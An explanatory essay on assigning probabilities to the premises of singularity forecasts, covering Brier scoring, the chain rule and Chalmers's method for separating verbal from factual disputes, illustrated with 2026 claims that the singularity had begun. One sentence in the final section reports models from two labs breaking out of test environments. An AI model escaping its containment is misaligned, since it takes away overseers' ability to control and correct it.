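# Assigning probabilities to the premises of a singularity forecast, and separating disputes about facts from disputes about definitions

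## What a singularity forecast claims and what its probability means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines far more intelligent than people change the world beyond recognition. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a short essay in 1993, and forecasters have attached dates and probabilities to it since. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, gives "the singularity by 2035" a probability of 80%, and another, Ben, gives it 10%.

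That looks like a large disagreement, and it may be one. To find out, we would need to know what each of them would accept as a singularity, whether they agree on what AI systems can already do, and what a figure like 80% means for an event that can happen at most once. Each figure is a headline probability, a single number for a whole forecast. The forecast relies on premises, which are separate statements that could be false.

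Most versions of the singularity story involve three ideas. Human-level AI can do people's intellectual work about as well as they can. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round makes the next one faster, might lead from the first to the second. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. In a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes, he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. In the kind of explosion that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes, years of AI progress would arrive within months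 or less. People use "the singularity" to mean any of these three things, and several others.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Ana's 80% is usually read as a degree of belief, a measure of how confident she is. Probability can also be read as a frequency, such as the share of a coin's tosses that land heads, but this works badly for events that happen only once. *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, in which the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. The years to 2035 will also happen only once, so Ana's 80% can't be the share of repeated trials that produce a singularity.

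A bet helps show what a probability means. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the singularity comes by 2035 and nothing otherwise. Ana's 80% means that she considers 80 cents a fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Ben's fair price is 10 cents. If they have the same event in mind, Ben should be happy to sell Ana the ticket for 45 cents, and each will expect to come out 35 cents ahead.

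Ana and Ben may find the ticket hard to write, though. A bet on something that nobody can verify does not measure belief in it, because the buyer also has to consider whether the prize will ever be paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* discusses this limitation. Ana and Ben would need resolution criteria, which are written rules about which observations make the ticket pay. They would also have to consider what a dollar would be worth after a singularity. In 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have won him a million pounds if the world ended during that August's solar eclipse, but he could not have collected the money. Because of such problems, philosophers often ask only what price a person thinks fair, whether or not anybody trades.

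Fair prices also have to be consistent with each other. Say Ana puts 50% on the singularity coming before 2031 and 30% on its coming between 2031 and 2035, but on another day prices the whole period at 70%. A bookmaker can buy the ticket for the whole period from her at 70 cents and sell her the two shorter ones for 50 and 30. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses 10 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. People are open to one if and only if their prices break the rules of probability.

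The other way to give a forecast content is to score it afterwards. The best-known scoring rule comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared the probability given to each possible outcome with what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, then squared the gaps and added them up. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the singularity comes by 2035, the scores are:

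- Ana: (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08
- Ben: (0.1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 1.62

If it doesn't come, Ana scores 1.28 and Ben 0.02. (Many people now count only one of the two gaps, which halves every figure.)

The score squares the errors so that forecasters do best by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose Ana believes 80% but considers announcing 100% to sound decisive. She would expect a score of 0 with probability 0.8 and a score of 2 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.40. If she announces 80%, the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them up "is fooling nobody but himself". In general, someone who believes p and announces f expects a score of 2(f − p)² + 2p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper.

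The score on a single forecast is mostly luck. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which means whether the things a forecaster rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Often they don't. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast probability was 80% or more. A skilled forecaster also distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. In a set of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecaster, who could partly tell wet occasions from dry ones, scored a better 0.19.

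A singularity forecast can be tested only once, so the best available check is the forecaster's record on nearer-term questions, though skill at those may not carry over. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the hours a human expert would need. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is only one question, but it is some reason to suspect that the panel's long-range dates are also too late.

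### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Splitting a headline probability into premises takes one more tool. A conditional probability is the probability of one statement on the supposition that another is true. The notation P(B|A) stands for the probability of B supposing A, and the definition is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In words: of the cases where A holds, the share where B holds too.

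A traveller has to change trains on the way to a dinner. The first train runs on time (A) on 90 out of 100 such trips, so P(A) is 0.9. On 72 of those 90, the traveller catches the connection (B), so P(B|A) is 0.8. On 54 of those 72, the traveller also arrives before the food is cold (C), so P(C|A and B) is 0.75. All three things happen on 54 of the 100 trips, so the probability of all three is 0.54, which equals 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75.

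The algebra follows the same path. Multiplying both sides of the definition by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Now treat "A and B" as a single statement and repeat the step to bring in C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the chain rule. It holds for any three statements, provided that each factor supposes everything before it.

Karnofsky stated a forecast in this form in *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021. He gave a probability of about two-thirds that AI able to automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress would arrive this century. If it did, he gave a probability of at least one-half that humans would soon cease to be the main force in events. If that happened too, he gave a probability of at least one-half that whatever had taken over would be able to build a stable, galaxy-wide civilization. The product is at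 least one-sixth. A reader who thinks that is too high can say which of the three probabilities they would lower.

It is easy to drop the condition when repeating a conditional figure. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that does two things. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. And it costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave 80% to most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists. Supposing that happens, the median date was 2050. It is tempting to report this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the chain rule gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (Even that is approximate, since the medians of a group need not multiply the way one person's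 beliefs do.)

### Necessary and sufficient premises

The chain rule gives the probability that all the premises are true, which may differ from the probability of the conclusion. A premise is necessary if the conclusion cannot be true without it, and sufficient if its truth guarantees the conclusion. The conclusion is therefore at most as probable as any necessary premise and at least as probable as any sufficient one.

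Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's story into three events: computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years (A), a rapid and repeated increase in those computers' own intelligence (B), and the transformation of the world (C). He takes A to be necessary for B, and B for C. On that assumption C can only happen along with the other two, and the chain rule gives the probability of C itself:

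P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

One of Nielsen's readers doubted that C needs B. Minds made of software could be copied as fast as any program, with no years of schooling, and could run faster than a brain, so they might transform the world without becoming cleverer than people. If the reader is right, multiplying the probabilities of the premises leaves out one way of reaching C. Suppose the probability of A is 0.5, of B given A is 0.5, and of C given B is 0.6. The product is 0.15. If human-level machines would still have a 0.2 chance of transforming the world when B fails, that adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the total rises to 0.20. So anyone who disputes a forecast by attacking a premise has to check whether the conclusion needs that premise.

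Good claimed that his machine would be sufficient for an explosion. He wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow, which amounts to a conditional probability of 1. AI researchers have been less sure. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and asked some to suppose that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is less than Good assumed his machine could do. On that supposition, the median respondent gave explosive technological progress a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty.

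### Four ways for two forecasters to differ

Ana's 80% and Ben's 10% could differ because they define "singularity" differently, or because they disagree about present facts, about causes and what will happen next, or about values.

People who agree on the facts can give very different probabilities for superintelligence because they define the word differently. In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the old term's legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. In the usual sense, a superintelligence has to surpass the best human minds in virtually every field. Someone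 who follows the order's definition should put 100% on superintelligence by 2035, since such systems are already widespread. Someone who follows the usual sense can agree with that person about every existing machine and still say 10%. Differing definitions may also explain some of the public disagreement from July to September 2026 over whether the singularity had already begun.

It isn't always clear how much of the difference between forecasts comes from their wording. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and another when all occupations would become fully automatable. The two events sound nearly the same, but the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far apart.

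Ana and Ben could also agree on what the word means but have different information about the present. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If Ben last checked in the spring, his information is badly out of date. Showing him the newer figure may resolve the disagreement, although companies keep much of the relevant data private.

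Ana and Ben may also both know the figure and draw different conclusions from it. Ana expects automated research to feed on itself. Ben expects good ideas to become harder to find, or experiments to run short of computing power. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, so two well-informed people can disagree about it without either being careless. Real forecasts differ in this way even when their definitions are stated. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the forecasters in its survey for 2025 had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is twenty years earlier than the expert panel's 2050, even though the milestone looks harder, so differences in wording can hardly explain the gap.

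Values should not affect a probability, because hoping for an event or dreading it is no evidence that it will happen. They still affect the probabilities people give. Someone who wants to warn others may round up, and someone who admires the idea of a singularity may refuse to apply the word to a disappointing outcome, which turns a disagreement about values into one about definitions.

Once Ana and Ben define the word, only their difference over its meaning disappears. A difference over values can persist however long they discuss it. Differences over facts, causes and the future call for evidence. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* describes how people who start far apart tend to converge as they share evidence. Ana's 80% is odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and Ben's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose they see something five times as likely if the singularity is coming by 2035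 as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by five, which takes Ana to 95% and Ben to 36%. After three independent observations of that strength, Ana is at 99.8% and Ben at 93%. But the calculation assumes that they agree on how strongly each observation counts and that they are asking about the same event. If they are asking about different events, the same three observations could rightly leave Ana near certainty and Ben at 10%.

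## The different claims called "the singularity"

Ana and Ben can choose from many events that are called "the singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of the word in use, and many writers mix several of them. Five of the best-known versions are quite different predictions, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

### Minds beyond ours

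Good's 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His explosion needs one such machine, followed by a series of successors that keep improving. In the extracts from his writing on organism.earth, Good also considered it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his conditional claim that building one would lead to an explosion is still open.

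Good (1962) had earlier described a more modest route. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and then a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In that version he predicted an explosion in science, which is not quite the same as an explosion in intelligence.

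In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in intelligence but named it for its effect on human foresight. His singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The models fail because minds cleverer than ours make the most important decisions, which we can't understand, much as animals can't understand human affairs. Vinge called this superhumanity the essence of the singularity. He therefore distinguished his singularity from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had talked in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary progress.

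Vinge listed four routes to superhuman minds: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain, so these minds need not be AI systems. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). In the later notes, he also suggested that people who were themselves becoming smarter might find the singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. This complicates his definition, because the limit to prediction would then depend on who is predicting.

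The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the term for a broader change. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, describes the singularity as "a future period" of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He predicts that people will merge with their technology and become mostly non-biological, and he dates the singularity to 2045.

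Kurzweil argues that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. Sandberg puts this into equations. Let W be the world's stock of knowledge and W′ its rate of growth. If the rate is proportional to the stock, then W′ = kW, and knowledge grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil adds computing resources that also grow exponentially, so the equation becomes W′ = k·e^(ct)·W and the doubling time shrinks. Even then, W is finite at every date, and nothing in the equations makes 2045 or any other year special.

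### Growth without bound, and growth by degrees

Economists can define a singularity by economic growth, without mentioning minds. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) uses the word for growth whose rate rises without limit. For practical purposes, he dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years.

Whether this can happen depends on how easily producers can replace labour and other conventional inputs with information capital, Nordhaus's term for computers, software and the like. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, conventional inputs limit growth however fast computers improve. If it is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of inputs. Since the economy also produces that capital, it comes to consist largely of information capital producing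 more information capital, and growth keeps speeding up. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart.

He then proposed six tests of whether a singularity was approaching and applied them to US data that ended around 2015. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and capital had slowly fallen overall relative to output instead of growing ever faster. Productivity had also not surged broadly in the industries that use computers, as it should have if official statistics were missing the gains from computing. Estimates of the elasticity were too close to 1 to be conclusive. The other two tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of national income and information capital's share of all capital were both rising, but so slowly that a simple projection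 put the singularity about a century away or further.

The data predate today's AI systems, so the projection is a poor guide to the present. The tests are more useful, because anyone can rerun them on newer data. But the definition of a singularity changed between drafts. Nordhaus (2015), an earlier draft with the same title, also counted a singularity driven by demand, in which consumers spend a growing share of their money on fast-improving goods. By 2017 Nordhaus no longer counted this, because consumption growth in that case could rise only to the growth rate of the information sector.

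*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) makes the mildest of the five claims and the only one about the present. In June 2025, Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His evidence was that existing AI tools help researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it differed from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. He thought superintelligence was close but had not arrived. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", that people soon get used to each wonder, and that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes.

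Fortune (2025) interpreted the "event horizon" in Altman's post as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The phrase comes from black holes, where nobody outside can see past the horizon and nothing that crosses it can return. Writers in Vinge's tradition usually have the first property in mind. Altman seems to have meant the second. He can hardly have meant the first, since he went on to forecast AI systems with novel insights for 2026 and useful robots for 2027.

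Altman described progress as an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but an exponential curve looks that way from every point on it. If progress is "one smooth curve", anyone who announces that such a threshold has passed has to choose where the takeoff begins.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) divided singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. The accelerating change school holds that new technology speeds up further technological development, so the future will bring more change than our experience suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The event horizon school holds that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after them is absolutely unpredictable.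 The intelligence explosion school holds that minds that improve intelligence can then improve themselves. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress escalates like a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong ones tend to conflict. Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends it past the arrival of superhuman AI to make a prediction for 2099, for example, denies that the future is unpredictable. They also deny runaway improvement, because superhuman designers would not keep to the old schedule.

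Two claims that contradict each other can't both be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Anyone who is 70% sure that people can use smooth curves to date the inventions of 2099, and 70% sure that nobody can predict anything about 2099, has made a mistake.

Sandberg's list is longer. Besides accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, it includes:

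- technology that speeds up the development of technology
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as AI succeeding humanity
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point at which progress stops accelerating and starts to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time

The last two meanings, an inflexion point and infinite progress, are close to opposites. If the singularity is an inflexion point, it may already have happened. One study that Sandberg cites fitted curves to the history of physics and placed the midpoint in 1925. Simple equations can produce infinite progress, though few people expect it. Suppose knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, starting at 2% a year. It doubles in 25 years, doubles again in the next 12½, and becomes infinite in year 50. Sandberg thinks a model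 like this can describe growth well for a time and then stop applying as that date approaches, when some factor outside the model takes over.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. By discontinuity he meant a turning point in human history, though he allowed it to take anything from hours to decades. Not every use of the term clearly fits this account. Nordhaus's 20% threshold requires no superintelligence, and it is hard to say whether Altman's smooth curve contains a turning point. Eden also found two very different scenarios that do fit. In one, artificial superintelligence becomes one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people enhance themselves into superintelligent beings and overcome disease and ageing.

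In one heading, Eden calls some singularities "implausible, incoherent, or no singular", but his argument supports a weaker claim. He reports the views of critics who regard the idea as religious, and of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in cosmic evolution. Chaisson disputes how important the change would be but identifies no contradiction. Yudkowsky's conflicting strong claims are a better example of incoherence, though only when someone asserts them together.

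### What would have to be observed

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described the singularity as "an event or phase". Anyone writing resolution criteria has to decide which, because an event can be dated but someone has to choose where a phase begins and ends. In the table, only Nordhaus's 20% is a threshold an author chose. The other observations are what the definitions seem to require.

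| Meaning | What we would have to observe | Event or period | When we could date it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's explosion | A machine outdoes the best people at every intellectual activity, and its successors keep designing better machines | An event, then a process | The first machine at the time, given good tests; the explosion after several rounds |
| Vinge's limit to prediction | Superhuman minds exist, and forecasting methods that used to work stop working | An event, perhaps very sudden | The minds perhaps at the time; the failure of forecasts only in hindsight |
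| Kurzweil's acceleration and merger | Doubling times shrink across many technologies, and people become mostly non-biological | A period | Only in hindsight, since "irreversibly" takes time to check |
| Nordhaus's growth | Economic growth passes 20% a year and keeps rising | A threshold within a process | Once the statistics come out |
| Altman's gentle singularity | AI tools speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows without a break in the curve | A period | Only in hindsight, and by convention |

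The claims in two rows are harder to check than they look. Sandberg remarks that experts are usually poor at long-range forecasting, so a run of failed predictions would not show that Vinge's singularity had come. Forecasts would have to become much less accurate. No finite set of statistics can show that growth has no upper bound, which is presumably why Nordhaus needed a figure like 20%.

### Which claims imply which

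One claim implies another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Good's explosion implies superintelligence, because it begins with a machine that is already more intelligent than any person. It also implies that AI helps to build AI, which is the part of Altman's claim about the present. Neither of these implies Good's explosion. An intelligence explosion in the looser sense, in which AI merely improves AI faster and faster, doesn't guarantee superintelligence, because the process could stall first. Vinge's singularity implies superhuman minds, but those could be the minds of enhanced people.

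Most of the other assumed links between these claims fail. For example, superintelligence could arrive while the economy changes slowly. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises from a very low level by the same amount every year. The machines seem unimpressive for a long time, then pass through the narrow range of human ability and keep improving at the same rate. Economic growth could stay slow as well, because consumers "cannot eat the electronic output", as Nordhaus puts it, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. The singularity would then have happened if it is defined as superintelligence, but not if it is defined by the 20% threshold.

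That case is possible but may be unlikely. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon expected that computers would soon do anything a man can do, but that productivity would keep rising at about the same pace. Nordhaus replies that productivity would probably accelerate greatly if computers could do all that. They disagree about the conditional probability of rapid growth given that machines can replace people, so agreeing on a definition would not settle the dispute.

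Explosive growth is also possible without self-improvement. In Nordhaus's simulation, no machine redesigns itself and technology improves by a constant 10% a year, yet growth still accelerates, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar result with a different model, which Sandberg summarises. In it, machines that can do people's jobs become cheaper than people. Factories can build them to meet demand, whereas a human worker takes years to grow up, so the economy comes to double in months. The model does not assume that technological progress speeds up, and the machines only have to match human workers. A growth singularity therefore does not imply superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

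Change can also be fast and stay predictable. Suppose computing power, medicine and robotics all advance rapidly, but each invention arrives within a year or two of the date projected from trend lines. Kurzweil's acceleration would have happened, but the models that Vinge expects to fail would still work. Even superintelligence might leave a good deal predictable. Yudkowsky notes that nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. But anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Prediction can also fail without superhuman intelligence. Sandberg cites a simple model of prices in which, under some conditions, small errors about the present grow exponentially and ruin any long-range forecast.

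### Why a stronger claim is never more probable

A claim is at least as probable as anything sufficient for it, so these relations put limits on the numbers. If a stronger claim S implies a weaker claim W, the cases of W divide into those with S and those without it:

P(W) = P(S) + P(W and not S)

The last term can't be negative, so P(S) can't exceed P(W). Likewise, a singularity by 2035 can't be more probable than one by 2045.

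Each condition added to a definition of the singularity makes the claim stronger. Transpolitica defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is triggered by AI comprehensively more intelligent than people, takes at most about a decade, and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. A forecaster who gives 30% to all of that happening by 2045 must give at least 30% to the superhuman AI alone by that date, and could consistently give it 90%.

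Now suppose that Ana and Ben agree about everything except the word. Both give these probabilities for 2035, where each line includes the ones above it and the chain rule supplies the product:

- AI systems do most of the work of improving AI: 0.8
- This has produced a superintelligence: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Its successors are improving faster and faster, as Good expected: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2
- The world economy is growing by more than 20% a year: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

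Ana and Ben agree on the probability of every line. Ana says the singularity is 80% likely because she follows Altman in applying the term to the first line, while Ben says 10% because he reserves it for the last.

When neither of two claims implies the other, the reported probability of a singularity also depends on whether the forecaster requires both claims to be true or only one. A forecaster might give 40% to superintelligence by 2035, 25% to economic growth above 20% a year, and 15% to both. The probability of at least one is then 40 + 25 − 15 = 50%. This forecaster could truthfully report the chance of a singularity as 15%, 25%, 40% or 50%, depending on the definition.

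A claim is at least as probable as any stronger claim that implies it. If Ben gave the last line 90%, he would have to give at least 90% to all the others. The probability of a weaker claim only sets an upper limit on the probability of a stronger one, so Ana's 80% for the first line is compatible with anything from 0 to 80% for the last.

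## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

When Ana and Ben agree on every line of a list of events and still report 80% and 10%, they disagree only about a word. Real forecasters seldom have such a list, so they need another way to tell whether their disagreement is only about a word. The philosopher David Chalmers developed a method for arguments in philosophy that works for forecasts with little change.

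### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a puzzle from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves with him, always facing him with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that it depends on what "going round" means. The man does go round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people see the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

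Whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people as well as the sentence. If two people argue over "The man goes round the squirrel" because one of them thinks the animal is a mouse, their dispute is factual.

One common definition counts a dispute as verbal when the two sides use a sentence to make two different claims and agree about the truth of both. Chalmers considers this too narrow, because people can misunderstand a word even when they use it with the same meaning. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American remarks that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German who speaks good English replies that there are far fewer, because he assumes that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, a million million. He intends to use the word as English speakers do, so he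 wrongly denies exactly what the American asserted. The narrow definition therefore counts this as a real dispute, although the two agree about how many people there are.

Chalmers's broader definition, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. As a rough test, we can ask whether they would still disagree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. In Chalmers's examples, people who agree on what "planet" means will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on what "killed" means can still argue about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

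The word "wholly" allows for disputes that are partly verbal, as most disputes about the singularity probably are. Agreement can also be verbal, when two people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently.

Cohnitz objects that the broader definition works best if everyone who uses a word has beliefs about its meaning, yet young children use words well before they can think about meanings. He prefers to look at how each person would apply the word to a range of described situations. This approach is also more practical for forecasters. Ana may be unable to define "singularity", but she can read five short descriptions of 2035 and mark the ones she would call a singularity.

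### Banning the word

Comparing definitions is an unreliable way to detect a verbal dispute, since people use many words that they can't define. Chalmers's method of elimination does not need definitions. It has three steps:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with anything that both sides accept as a synonym.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides really disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
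3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least a factual dispute lies close by, and the parties can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, except in rare cases that involve very basic concepts.

The second step needs a test for when one dispute is part of another. Chalmers suggests that the new sentence qualifies if reasonable people who came to agree on it, whether as true or as false, would also agree about the old one. He excludes sentences that settle the matter only by settling what the word means. For example, two people who disagree about what Vinge wrote in 1993 could check his essay and change how they use "singularity", but they would learn nothing about AI.

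If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, the parties repeat the procedure on that word. In a dispute about the singularity, they would have to remove "intelligence explosion" and "event horizon" early, along with "takeoff", which Fortune explains as the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Chalmers offers the method as a rule of thumb. Nobody can apply it mechanically, because it relies on people recognising clear cases of factual and verbal disagreement.

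Chalmers has a quicker version for arguments of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They drop the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom-1 and the second freedom-2. If they still disagree, perhaps about whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, they have found a clearer question. If they agree about everything each ability involves and how much it is worth, their dispute was verbal.

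The gambit is easy to apply to the singularity:

- Singularity-1: AI systems do a substantial share of the work of making better AI systems.
- Singularity-2: machines surpass the best people at every intellectual task, and each generation designs the next without human help.

Ana and Ben can now say what they think about each. One of them may object that they still disagree about which of the two is *really* the singularity. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this remaining disagreement is about. They could survey how people use the word, but the result would not change what either of them should expect from AI. Chalmers recommends asking what we want to use the concept for. A government planning for unemployment and a laboratory planning for loss of control may need to watch for different events, and they can do so without deciding which one to call the singularity.

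### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman said this on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026, in a month when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as adding, "This is the moment." Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and now Altman's rival, wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity", as he had argued since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more cautious. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* traces his phrase "foothills of the singularity" to a company conference in May.

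Several academics disagreed, including Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who responded on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They wrote that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge. A singularity requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. They concluded that current systems do neither.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity". He therefore tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, the merging of people with AI, the end of our ability to see ahead, and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He concluded that we have not reached the singularity under any of them, though he called Hassabis's "foothills" safer.

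Two more sceptics appear in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that a singularity has to be "good at everything and change everything", and that people can identify one only in hindsight. Jon Crowcroft, who studies communications systems at Cambridge, called the executives' claims nonsense.

With "singularity" and its synonyms barred, this is roughly what each of them still asserts:

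| Person | What remains without the word |
|---|---|
| Altman | AI tools already help people build better AI (from his 2025 essay), and the coming change will be hugely good for the world |
| Musk | AI is already superhuman at many things |
| Hassabis | We are at an early stage of a much larger change |
| Riemer and Peter | AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do; models help to improve parts of AI systems, but people start every round of training |
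| Marcus | Current AI can do at most two of ten hard tasks on a list he drew up with a colleague; people can still switch it off; superintelligence will probably not arrive this decade |
| Seth | AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs, and weak at common sense and at acting in the physical world |
| Crowcroft | AI that does most of the work of improving AI is "slowly arriving"; human-level AI is a long way off |

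Most of these statements about the present can be true together. Musk's "superhuman at many things" is consistent with what Riemer and Peter wrote about drafting contracts and writing code, and with Seth's remarks about proofs. The statements also remain mostly compatible when "singularity" is split into singularity-1 and singularity-2. Riemer, Peter and Crowcroft accept that AI does some of the work in singularity-1, though they might not call the share substantial. Nobody in the table claims that singularity-2 has happened. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* likewise reports that the industry has not reached the point where AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. The argument about whether the singularity had already begun was therefore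 largely about definitions.

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at an International Monetary Fund (IMF) meeting that "The singularity is here". In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) supports this claim by quoting Vinge's 1993 essay, which Riemer and Peter used to reach the opposite answer. Neither side follows Vinge exactly. Riemer and Peter leave out his routes through biologically enhanced people. Clark's own summary is that AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep up, and it doesn't mention superhuman minds. If both sides mean whatever Vinge meant, they contradict each other, as with the American and the German. But checking Vinge's essay would show only who is using the word incorrectly, and we would learn nothing new about AI.

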